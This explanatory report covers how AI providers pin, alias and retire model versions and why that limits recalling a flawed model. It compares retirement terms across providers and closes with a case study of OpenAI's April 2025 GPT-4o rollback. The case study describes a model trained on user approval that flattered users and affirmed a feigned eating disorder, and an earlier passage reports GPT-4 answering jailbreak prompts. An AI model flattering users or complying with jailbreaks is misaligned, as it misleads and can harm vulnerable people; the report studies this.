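# API version pinning and deprecation schedules as limits on recalling a flawed AI model

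## How model versions are named, pinned, replaced and retired

A large language model is a program that generates text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights on their own servers and sell access in two ways. Members of the public use an app such as ChatGPT, which runs a version chosen by the provider, called the default model, unless the user picks another. Businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. A shop's support chatbot may run on the same model as ChatGPT without its users knowing.

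Providers replace their models often, and occasionally a new version has a flaw that testing missed. A provider can roll back its own app to an earlier version within about a day. Many API customers, however, have tied their software to one version and stay on it until the provider shuts it down, often after months of notice. This prolongs the flaw for customers who chose the flawed version but protects those who chose a version without it.

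### The model name in a request

Every request to these APIs includes a model name that determines which model answers. Some names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, identify a dated snapshot, a version whose weights the provider promises not to change. Others, such as chat-latest, are aliases, which the provider can point to a different version at any time. Customers pin a version by calling its snapshot name instead of an alias, but the provider still decides when any name stops working.

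The alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, and each time the company recommended a model other than chat-latest for production (software that serves real customers). OpenAI makes a firmer commitment about snapshots. In a June 2025 comment republished by the programmer Simon Willison, Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company never silently changes the model under an existing API name. He explicitly excepted chatgpt-4o-latest.

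Whether a model's name includes a date doesn't reliably show whether the name is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6, a name in the same format, is itself a snapshot because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reference page lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra under its heading for snapshots and aliases.

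An alias does not necessarily outlive its snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 in production asked whether plain gpt-5-mini would remain available after the dated version shut down, and whether it was safe to switch to it. Switching would not solve the problem, because OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on December 11, 2026.

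### One request on the day of a rollback

Suppose a provider released version A in spring and version B in summer, and B turns out to be flawed. Two firms run support chatbots with identical code except for the model name. The first uses an alias that tracks the provider's app, and the second uses B's dated name. The provider then makes A the default again, and people using the app get A with their next message. The provider also points the alias back to A, so the first firm's next request goes to A without anyone at the firm changing the code, and perhaps without anyone there noticing.

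The second firm's request still reaches B. To switch, someone at the firm has to hear about the flaw, choose another version, test the firm's prompts on it and release the change. A firm that had pinned A in the spring would never have run B. If the alias did not track the app, the provider would have to decide separately to repoint it, and the alias's users would stay on B until then.

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that software calling gpt-4 would automatically move to the new June version on June 27, 2023. Developers who wanted to keep the March version had to specify gpt-4-0314 in their requests.

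Returning to an older model can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query, and counted a regression wherever the model in use had matched the human judgement and its replacement did not. After a successful upgrade, returning to the older model could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had. A firm that uses an alias risks regressions whenever the provider points the alias to a newer or older model.

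### Fixes that leave the weights unchanged

The lightest alternative to replacing a flawed model is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app places before each conversation. Such an edit normally affects only that app. Anthropic updates the prompt for its website and mobile apps from time to time, but according to its *System prompts*, these updates do not apply to the API, where customers write their own instructions. If the provider suppresses a bad behavior by editing its app's prompt, the behavior persists in software that other developers build on the API.

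Filters apply even to customers who pin a model version, because they run on the provider's servers and check what goes into the model or comes out of it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company has sorted API requests by risk since GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold gets errors and a warning email, and if it carries on, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar checks in ChatGPT, the API and the company's coding tool, Codex. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer who names an exact model can still receive a refusal from a classifier, a smaller program that screens requests.

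Routing sends a request to a different model from the one the user selected. In Anthropic's own apps, when a classifier flags certain requests to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, the app reruns them on a less capable model and labels the answer. This rerouting is on by default in the apps, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that API customers must opt in. Those who do can choose the substitute model, and the response includes the name of the model that answered.

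Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but providers can still change the software around the model in ways that affect its behaviour. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The fix applied to API traffic under the same model names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic likewise warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change under a fixed name and slightly alter behaviour.

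Filters are useful for some flaws, since a provider can block requests for dangerous laboratory methods on every version at once. It is harder to see how a filter would deal with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. Sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations on any subject, so a filter would have to judge the honesty of nearly every answer. Anthropic's published refusal categories include nothing like sycophancy.

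### Why customers pin

Developers usually pin a model version because they have tested their prompts on it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, treats a prompt as a specification of behaviour that a different model may interpret differently. It describes applications that put one user query through a safety check, intent classification, rewriting, answering and formatting, each with its own prompt. Each prompt needs new tests when the model changes. A firm that has to show a regulator its validation records must also update those records, because the existing test results cover only one version.

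*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared older and newer models on six benchmarks and found that updates could raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases that had worked. No single measurement, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, predicted which cases would break. In 2023, OpenAI said it let customers pin model versions because the new versions had improved on most metrics but might have got worse at some tasks.

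Researchers need fixed versions too, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, which could be redirected to a different version. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

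### The 2023 study of changes in GPT-4

The best-known evidence of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the same prompts and a low-randomness setting. The revised version covers eight tasks. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number is prime, half of them about primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

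Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the paper did not support this. All 500 numbers in its arithmetic test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite". The first version's programming test checked only whether code would run exactly as delivered, not whether it was correct. The June model had begun to add formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as delivered.

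The revision addresses part of this. With the extra text stripped out, GPT-4's score on the programming problems rose from 52% to 70%. The arithmetic result is still in dispute, because Chen and colleagues added composite numbers and found that the March model classified most of them correctly. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a five, which is enough to show that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts.

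Neither side disputes that behaviour changed, and a change alone can cause problems for a customer. A program that expects bare code fails when formatting marks appear around it, even if the code is good. The changes were also much larger than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion-survey questions differently in June than in March, while running the same snapshot twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. James Zou, one of the three authors, told Scientific American that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

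Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 sensitive questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. This one asked the model to play an amoral chatbot. The March version answered 78% of the questions directly, and the June version answered 31%. Customers who stayed on the March snapshot to keep their prompts working therefore also kept the version that was easier to misuse.

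On July 20, 2023, OpenAI postponed the shutdown of the March snapshots from September 13, 2023 until at least June 13, 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry* reported the extension at the time. The extension came in the same month as the study, but OpenAI attributed it to feedback from customers and its community and did not mention the study, so any causal link is a guess.

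### What breaks when an application changes model

Customers have reason to worry about forced model changes. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models scheduled for shutdown, and matched 5,139 of them to official shutdown dates. Among the changes tied to models already shut down, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, and the median delay was 39 days. Late changes were less common when customers had longer notice.

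Two coders read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a broken product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage. Most of the rest tidied up lists of models. The 82% is therefore not a failure rate, although Kim's abstract comes close to presenting it as one. The sample also leaves out private company code and any project whose developers did not name the old model when they recorded the change.

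Requests often returned an error, but in about 8% of genuine migrations the software hid the failure. In one case, a tool for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old one had accepted, so changing the model name alone did not restore service. In 94% of cases, developers had written the model name directly into the source code. Only 4.5% of the recorded changes mentioned an evaluation or regression test, which suggests that most of these projects swapped models without measuring what else had changed.

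Larger firms are more careful and take longer. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts, Sim and colleagues, 2026) comes from a company that has over a dozen products using language models and has faced a forced migration roughly every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema, Halder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first migration at the software company Tursio took a couple of months, and that a standing set of tests later cut this to a couple of weeks. A customer moving off a flawed version with the same care would need about as long, even if the provider announced the flaw immediately.

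### Reverting, closing, retiring and deleting

Journalists often write that a provider "pulled" a model, which can mean four different things. One is reverting a default, which changes what people get in the provider's app but doesn't necessarily affect a customer who requests the withdrawn version by name.

Closing a model to new customers limits its spread but lets existing customers keep using it. Microsoft did this with older OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, barring new customers first and retiring the models for existing ones on July 5, 2024. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train their own variants of a model. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new training jobs in January 2027. Variants that customers have already made will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying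 models.

Retirement, which OpenAI calls shutdown, is the point at which requests to a model start to fail. It normally follows deprecation, the announcement that starts the notice period. Of naming, pinning, replacing and retiring a model, only retiring it works as a recall in the everyday sense of ending use by existing customers. EU law defines "recall" separately. However, OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

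Retiring a model does not require deleting its weights, which would make the model impossible to recover. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, as Kim notes, so it could in principle put one back into service.

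## Published retirement terms at five providers

A provider's retirement terms determine how long the customers who are slowest to upgrade can keep using a flawed pinned version. OpenAI publishes these terms for its API, and Anthropic publishes them for Claude in *Model deprecations*.

Microsoft sells access to models from many developers through Foundry, a catalogue on its Azure cloud. Amazon does the same through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers those launched earlier. Google sells its Gemini models to developers through the Gemini API and to Google Cloud customers through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), which has separate rules. The table gives the Microsoft and Google Cloud terms as of May 2026 and the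 rest as of autumn 2026.

| Service | Minimum notice | Minimum life | Previews | Automatic upgrade | Safety exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models | None stated | As little as 2 weeks' notice | No; requests fail | Yes, for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | A "not sooner than" date for each model, usually a year after release | No separate rule | No; requests fail | None stated |
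| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days, with the date set at launch | 18 months; less for some developers' models | 30 days' notice | Yes, on standard deployments, unless the customer refuses | Yes, for compliance or security |
| AWS Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | A date on the model's card, where one applies | No separate rule | No; requests fail | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms |
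| AWS Bedrock, older models | 6 months | 12 months | No separate rule | No; requests fail | None stated |
| Google Gemini API | None stated for stable models | None stated | 2 weeks' notice | Yes, in several recent cases | None stated |
| Google Cloud | None stated; new access closes 1 month before retirement | None stated | No separate rule | No; requests fail | None stated |

### Notice and minimum life

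OpenAI's six-month notice period applies to generally available models, meaning those released as finished products. Specialised variants, such as the Codex models for programming, get at least three months. OpenAI sometimes gives more notice than it has promised. Customers of gpt-5.3-codex have six months, and customers of gpt-5.5-cyber-preview have almost three, though OpenAI could have withdrawn that model after two weeks.

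Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and its last six notices ran from 60 to 62 days. It also lists a date for each active model before which it does not plan to retire that model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, that date is November 9, 2027.

Microsoft sets the retirement date when a model launches, normally 18 months ahead. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months and emails those still using it at least 60 days before retirement. It does not name the replacement until 90 to 120 days before retirement, on the grounds that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers had to move. Customers therefore have only about three months to test the new model, and those who reserve capacity in particular regions may get only about 30 days. Microsoft does not grant extensions.

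A minimum life can delay a flawed model's retirement for longer than a notice period would, because it runs from the model's release rather than from the discovery of the flaw. Suppose Anthropic found a serious flaw in Fable 5.2 in December 2026. With 60 days' notice it could retire the model in February 2027, but the earliest retirement date it has published is nine months after that. Anthropic labels these dates tentative, so it may be able to move one earlier.

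Amazon calls its notice period the Legacy period. During this period, new customers cannot start using the model, and existing customers may lose access if they make no requests for 15 days. Most models launched under the newer terms have a six-month Legacy period, and the rest have 45 days. Customers can check the model's card to see which applies before building on it.

After at least three months in the Legacy period, a Bedrock model enters what AWS calls public extended access, when the model's maker may raise its price before retirement. The increase gives customers a reason to leave early without cutting off those who need more time. It would do little about a newly discovered flaw, though, because customers could normally keep using the model for three months before paying more.

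AWS has not always given six months' notice. In October 2026 it gave customers of several old Claude models 31 to 43 days in a few regions. For example, it told Claude 3 Haiku customers in its São Paulo region on October 13 that it would retire the model on November 13. The higher-price phase began on the day of the notice. AWS had already removed Claude 3 Haiku from its main regions in September, so these later retirements may have been cleanup, but AWS does not explain them.

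Google promises the least of the five providers. It says stable models on the Gemini API "usually don't change" and recommends them for production, but states no minimum notice for retiring one. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on August 13, 2026. Google deprecated it 56 days later, on October 8, and began sending its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had given no earlier warning in its changelog.

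Google also gave short notice for older models. On September 18, it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. On November 2, it deprecated two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, effective December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Gemini 4 Argon was Google's most capable model when it came out on October 13. With two weeks' notice, Google plans to redirect its traffic to Gemini 4 Carbon on December 15, nine weeks after Argon's release.

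Google Cloud's customers have usually had longer. Google announces a model's retirement date on Google Cloud once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date. It kept each of the four Gemini 1.5 versions it lists available for exactly one year.

### Previews

Preview models are the easiest to withdraw. OpenAI and Microsoft advise against relying on them for important production software, whereas Google says developers may use its previews in production. All three have promised some notice, but Google gave 11 days instead of its promised two weeks when it announced on February 26, 2026, that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on March 9. It then redirected the old model name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

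Microsoft gives each preview model a retirement date at launch, typically 90 days away, and sometimes extends it. At retirement, it moves every customer to a newer preview or to the finished model, with no opt-out. If there is no replacement, requests fail. Microsoft could therefore remove a flawed preview from Foundry within about a month of deciding to replace it, even for customers who never read the notice.

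### Microsoft's upgrade settings and Google's rerouting

For finished models, Microsoft lets customers decide how their software moves on. A customer on Azure creates a deployment, a named connection to one model version, and can give it one of three upgrade settings:

- OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable moves the deployment when Microsoft selects a new default version.
- OnceCurrentVersionExpired keeps it on its present version until retirement and then moves it.
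- NoAutoUpgrade never moves it, so the deployment stops working at retirement.

If Microsoft made a sound version the default, deployments set to OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable would automatically move off the flawed one. But Microsoft describes this as a way to upgrade and does not say whether it would also use it to return customers to an older version. The other two settings keep a deployment on the flawed version for the same length of time. After that, one switches it to a model the customer may not have tested, and the other stops it from answering. A hospital or bank that must validate each version might reasonably prefer no answer.

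These settings don't cover provisioned deployments, for which the customer reserves computing capacity in advance, and Microsoft never upgrades those automatically. The customer can ask Azure to shift the traffic, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, or build a second deployment and switch over after testing it. Automatic upgrades of other deployments can be abrupt. When Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots in March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on that tier.

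Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to switch to a replacement model themselves. If nobody changes the model name before the old model is retired, requests fail. This is disruptive, but the customer's software never starts using an unfamiliar model without someone choosing it.

Google, by contrast, recently deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Gemini API and redirected requests for them to their successors. It had done the same with a dated Gemini 2.5 Pro preview in May 2025. Redirection keeps software running in simple cases, but the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash also changed the price and some of the available request settings. According to Releasebot, Google has also warned that Gemini 4 Carbon can spend longer on complex tasks than Argon does, which may make answers slower and more expensive.

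Rerouting is the most effective arrangement at any of the five providers for recalling a flawed model, because it reaches every customer on the chosen day. It also protects customers least when the successor is flawed. Google's published Gemini API terms include no customer option comparable to NoAutoUpgrade.

### One model with several retirement dates

A model's developer may not control when every customer loses access to it. Anthropic applies its retirement dates to its own API and to several cloud services it operates, including Claude on Microsoft Foundry. Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the Claude service it manages.

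Amazon Bedrock customers can use some Claude models for about four to five months after Anthropic retires them on its own API. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, but it remains available on Bedrock until January 8, 2027. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the dates are November 30, 2026 and April 8, 2027. If either model had a flaw, Anthropic's retirement would end exposure to it only for customers of services that follow Anthropic's schedule.

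The dates for fine-tuned models can differ even more. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 together with the original on January 14, 2027. Under Microsoft's May 2026 terms, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 deployments keep running until October 14, 2027, nine months later. A fine-tuned model could inherit a flaw from the original, so the flaw could remain in use on Azure after OpenAI retires the original.

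Google's two services differ in which models they support. The Gemini API was already rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026, but Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* on November 16 still listed both among the models supported by a new discounted service.

Google's retirement dates have confused some customers. One asked in a developer forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, why the model had no shutdown date on the Gemini API but an October 20, 2026 retirement date on Google Cloud, and whether this was a documentation error or a difference in policy. Another customer had an email from Google that listed October 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and documentation that listed October 16.

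That second customer, who wrote *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, also had no replacement to move to. The firm ran a family wellness app and had to process its data in Canada, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only on global, US or EU services. Google's release notes show that Gemini 3.8 Flash did not become generally available in its Canadian region until November 9. If Google had withdrawn Gemini 2.5 Flash overnight because of a flaw, this customer might have had no lawful substitute on the same platform.

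An announced retirement date doesn't guarantee that every customer will stop using the model that day. In September 2026, Google postponed the Google Cloud retirement of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from October 2026 to March 2027. Amazon allows a model's developer to arrange privately to keep serving a customer after the public end date, and OpenAI may similarly sell dedicated capacity after shutdown.

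### Safety exceptions and their use

OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The exception covers all its models and sets no shorter minimum, so on its face OpenAI could retire a dangerous model the same day. The exception does not define "safety", so OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a flaw counts as a safety concern. Helping users make weapons surely would, and sycophancy could, since flattering bad advice can harm vulnerable people.

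Microsoft's wording is narrower. The company reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has compliance or security issues, and refers customers to the Azure terms of service for details. Security usually means protection against attack or data theft, so sycophancy doesn't obviously qualify unless a law or regulator makes it a compliance matter.

Amazon's lifecycle terms state no general exception for safety or compliance. Unusually, its entry for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, adopts OpenAI's retirement terms in full, which include such an exception. AWS sets no minimum availability date of its own for the model. If OpenAI retired it early for safety reasons, Bedrock customers would have no separate grace period. Retired Claude models still run on Bedrock, and GPT-6.1 Sol is the only model whose terms rule this out.

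Anthropic's retirement terms contain no exception to the 60-day notice period, and its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract with its business customers, has no clause on retiring a flawed model. The contract does let Anthropic suspend a customer's access to "any portion or all" of its services on grounds that include a risk to the services or an attack on them, a breach of Anthropic's usage rules, and a legal ban on providing the service.

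Whether this could serve as a safety exception depends on the flaw. A legal ban would clearly allow a suspension. The risk clause covers risks to the services, which suggests threats such as hacking rather than harm a model does to its users. Anthropic could argue that a flaw attackers were exploiting put the service at risk, but that argument would be strained for a model that flatters people. The contract also lets Anthropic end its relationship with a customer on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises for retiring one model. However, this would be a clumsy way to withdraw a single version because the customer would lose access to every Claude model.

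Google has stated no safety exception for stable Gemini models. Such an exception matters most when a provider has promised a minimum notice period, and Google has not, so it can already retire a model as quickly as it likes.

In their published lists, none of these providers attributes the early retirement of a text model to safety. Anthropic gave at least 60 days' notice for every retirement in its history, which goes back to September 2024. OpenAI does not mention safety for any of the pending shutdowns it lists. Google typically names a newer replacement, and Microsoft gives no example of an emergency retirement. These lists show only what the providers have announced, so a provider could still have retired a model for safety reasons by private agreement with customers or without explanation.

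On October 14, 2026, OpenAI told customers that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on January 14, 2027, together with GPT-4o. Those appear to be generally available models, so the policy would require six months' notice, but customers got three. OpenAI gives no reason, so customers cannot tell from the notice whether it invoked the exception, classed the models differently or departed from its policy.

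The exceptions also allow a provider to act quickly but do not require it to. A provider that finds a flaw can keep to the ordinary schedule if it decides that sudden outages would harm customers more than the flaw does.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the notice period can matter. Suppose a flawed version receives 8 million requests a day through an alias and 2 million from customers who have pinned it, and the flaw affects every answer. The provider decides to revert and starts the notice period on the same day.

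Alias traffic to the flawed version falls evenly to zero over one day. It averages 4 million requests a day during that time, so alias users receive 4 million more flawed answers. The total for pinned customers depends on how long they have and when they leave. If they leave at a steady rate over 60 days, their traffic averages 1 million requests a day and they receive 60 million flawed answers. If they all wait until the last day, they receive 120 million.

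| Notice period | Flawed answers if pinned customers leave steadily | If all wait until the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 million | 28 million |
| 60 days | 60 million | 120 million |
| 180 days | 180 million | 360 million |

Pinned customers send a fifth of the requests, but if they leave at a steady rate over a 14-day notice period, they receive three and a half times as many further flawed answers as alias users do. Over a 180-day period, they receive 45 times as many. If the provider rerouted the pinned name over one day, as Google might, pinned customers would receive 1 million further flawed answers. They would also have no time to test the replacement, which could cause errors that the example does not count.

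A flaw that affected one answer in a hundred would divide all these totals by a hundred without changing the comparison. The share of pinned traffic matters more, but surprisingly little. Let *s* be that share and *T* the notice period in days. With steady departures, pinned customers receive more flawed answers than alias users when *s* × *T* is greater than 1 − *s*, or equivalently when *s* is above 1/(*T* + 1). This threshold is about 6.7% of requests for 14 days' notice, 1.6% for 60 days and 0.6% for 180 days.

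### Data on the use of old versions

The providers' retirement pages don't give the share of requests that go to pinned or outdated versions, so they neither support nor refute the assumed 20%. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently have the data, since both email customers who are actively using a model that is about to retire, and Anthropic lets each customer download its own usage by model.

Statements from two providers indirectly suggest that old versions carry a meaningful amount of traffic. When Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026, it said it needed enough capacity for existing work on them and for new applications. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Old models must therefore take up enough hardware to be worth reclaiming, but this may not reflect heavy use, since a provider may have to reserve machines even for a model that few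 people use. The statements make a pinned share above 1.6% plausible, but they do not measure it.

Kim's GitHub study gives better evidence on when customers leave. Most moves off models that had been shut down came after the deadline, which is closer to the example's last-day column than to steady departures. Moves that late would add nothing to the total, because the flawed model would already be shut down.

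However, Kim counted code changes, not requests. One large company can send more traffic than thousands of small public projects, and it has more to lose from an outage, so traffic may move earlier than the typical project does. A longer notice period gives a flaw more time to do harm, but Kim's results suggest that it also leaves fewer customers on the old model when that model is shut down.

The shutdowns in that study appear to have been mostly routine. Customers who hear only that a newer model is available can reasonably wait until the deadline to switch, but they have a stronger reason to switch at once if they learn from the notice that their current model is giving users bad advice.

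## The April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o and the version it restored

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. The rollback took about a day, and API customers who had pinned an older snapshot never received the update. But the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and it apparently remained the default for more than three months.

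### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

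Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a more disturbing exchange, in which a user feigned an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote the affirmations they requested, celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness.

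By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording before and after, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted. The change replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the new prompt was a temporary workaround and that the old one hadn't caused the problem, although many people thought it had. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights and a prompt can't simply switch it off.

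OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday, April 28. It took around 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. Free users got the earlier version overnight, and paying users got it on Tuesday. By then the flawed version had been in full use for about four days, and OpenAI had taken roughly half of that time to notice the problem.

### How user feedback rewarded flattery

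OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o through post-training, a second stage of training that shapes how the model answers. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

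The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes, in combination, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can reverse what the model learns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. If feedback counts half as much as the primary signal, flattery gains 0.25 and loses 0.3, so training discourages it. If feedback counts 0.7 times as much, flattery gains 0.35 and still loses 0.3, so training encourages it, even though users' tastes are the same.

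The feedback signal may not have been the only cause. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that each might have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with the others. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

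### Why testing missed the problem

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

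The A/B test had the same weakness as the training because it also measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product. A model trained to earn approval will do well on such a test whether it earns it by being useful or by flattering people, so a larger test would have had the same problem.

A test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, but OpenAI's deployment process didn't include one. The omission was surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the goals OpenAI wanted.

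OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than its post suggests. Either way, OpenAI chose good numbers over its testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

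OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would announce small updates and list their known limitations.

The next rollback listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* came on June 6, 2025, and involved another model, o4-mini. OpenAI withdrew a version it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Such monitoring, like a filter, may not help much with sycophancy.

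### Which version OpenAI restored

OpenAI did not identify the restored version in either of its two posts about the incident. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", and the second refers to the previous GPT-4o version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20.

The evidence is against this. OpenAI's release notes list two updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between November 2024 and April 2025, one on January 29 and one on March 27, so the version immediately before the April update was the March one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm this with information from inside the company, reporting that OpenAI went back to a version released in late March and known internally as GG. The newsletter may have made its mistake because its writers looked for the previous version in the API documentation, where the November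 snapshot was the newest general-purpose GPT-4o with a date in its name.

The March version had already caused concern. That month, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began getting puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded some to colleagues and asked them to investigate. The March update may not have caused these conversations, since it came out only at the end of the month and some of them may have been with the January version.

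In a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for making the model's personality too sycophantic. Taken literally, this includes the March version as well as the April one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries read it that way and count GG among the sycophantic versions.

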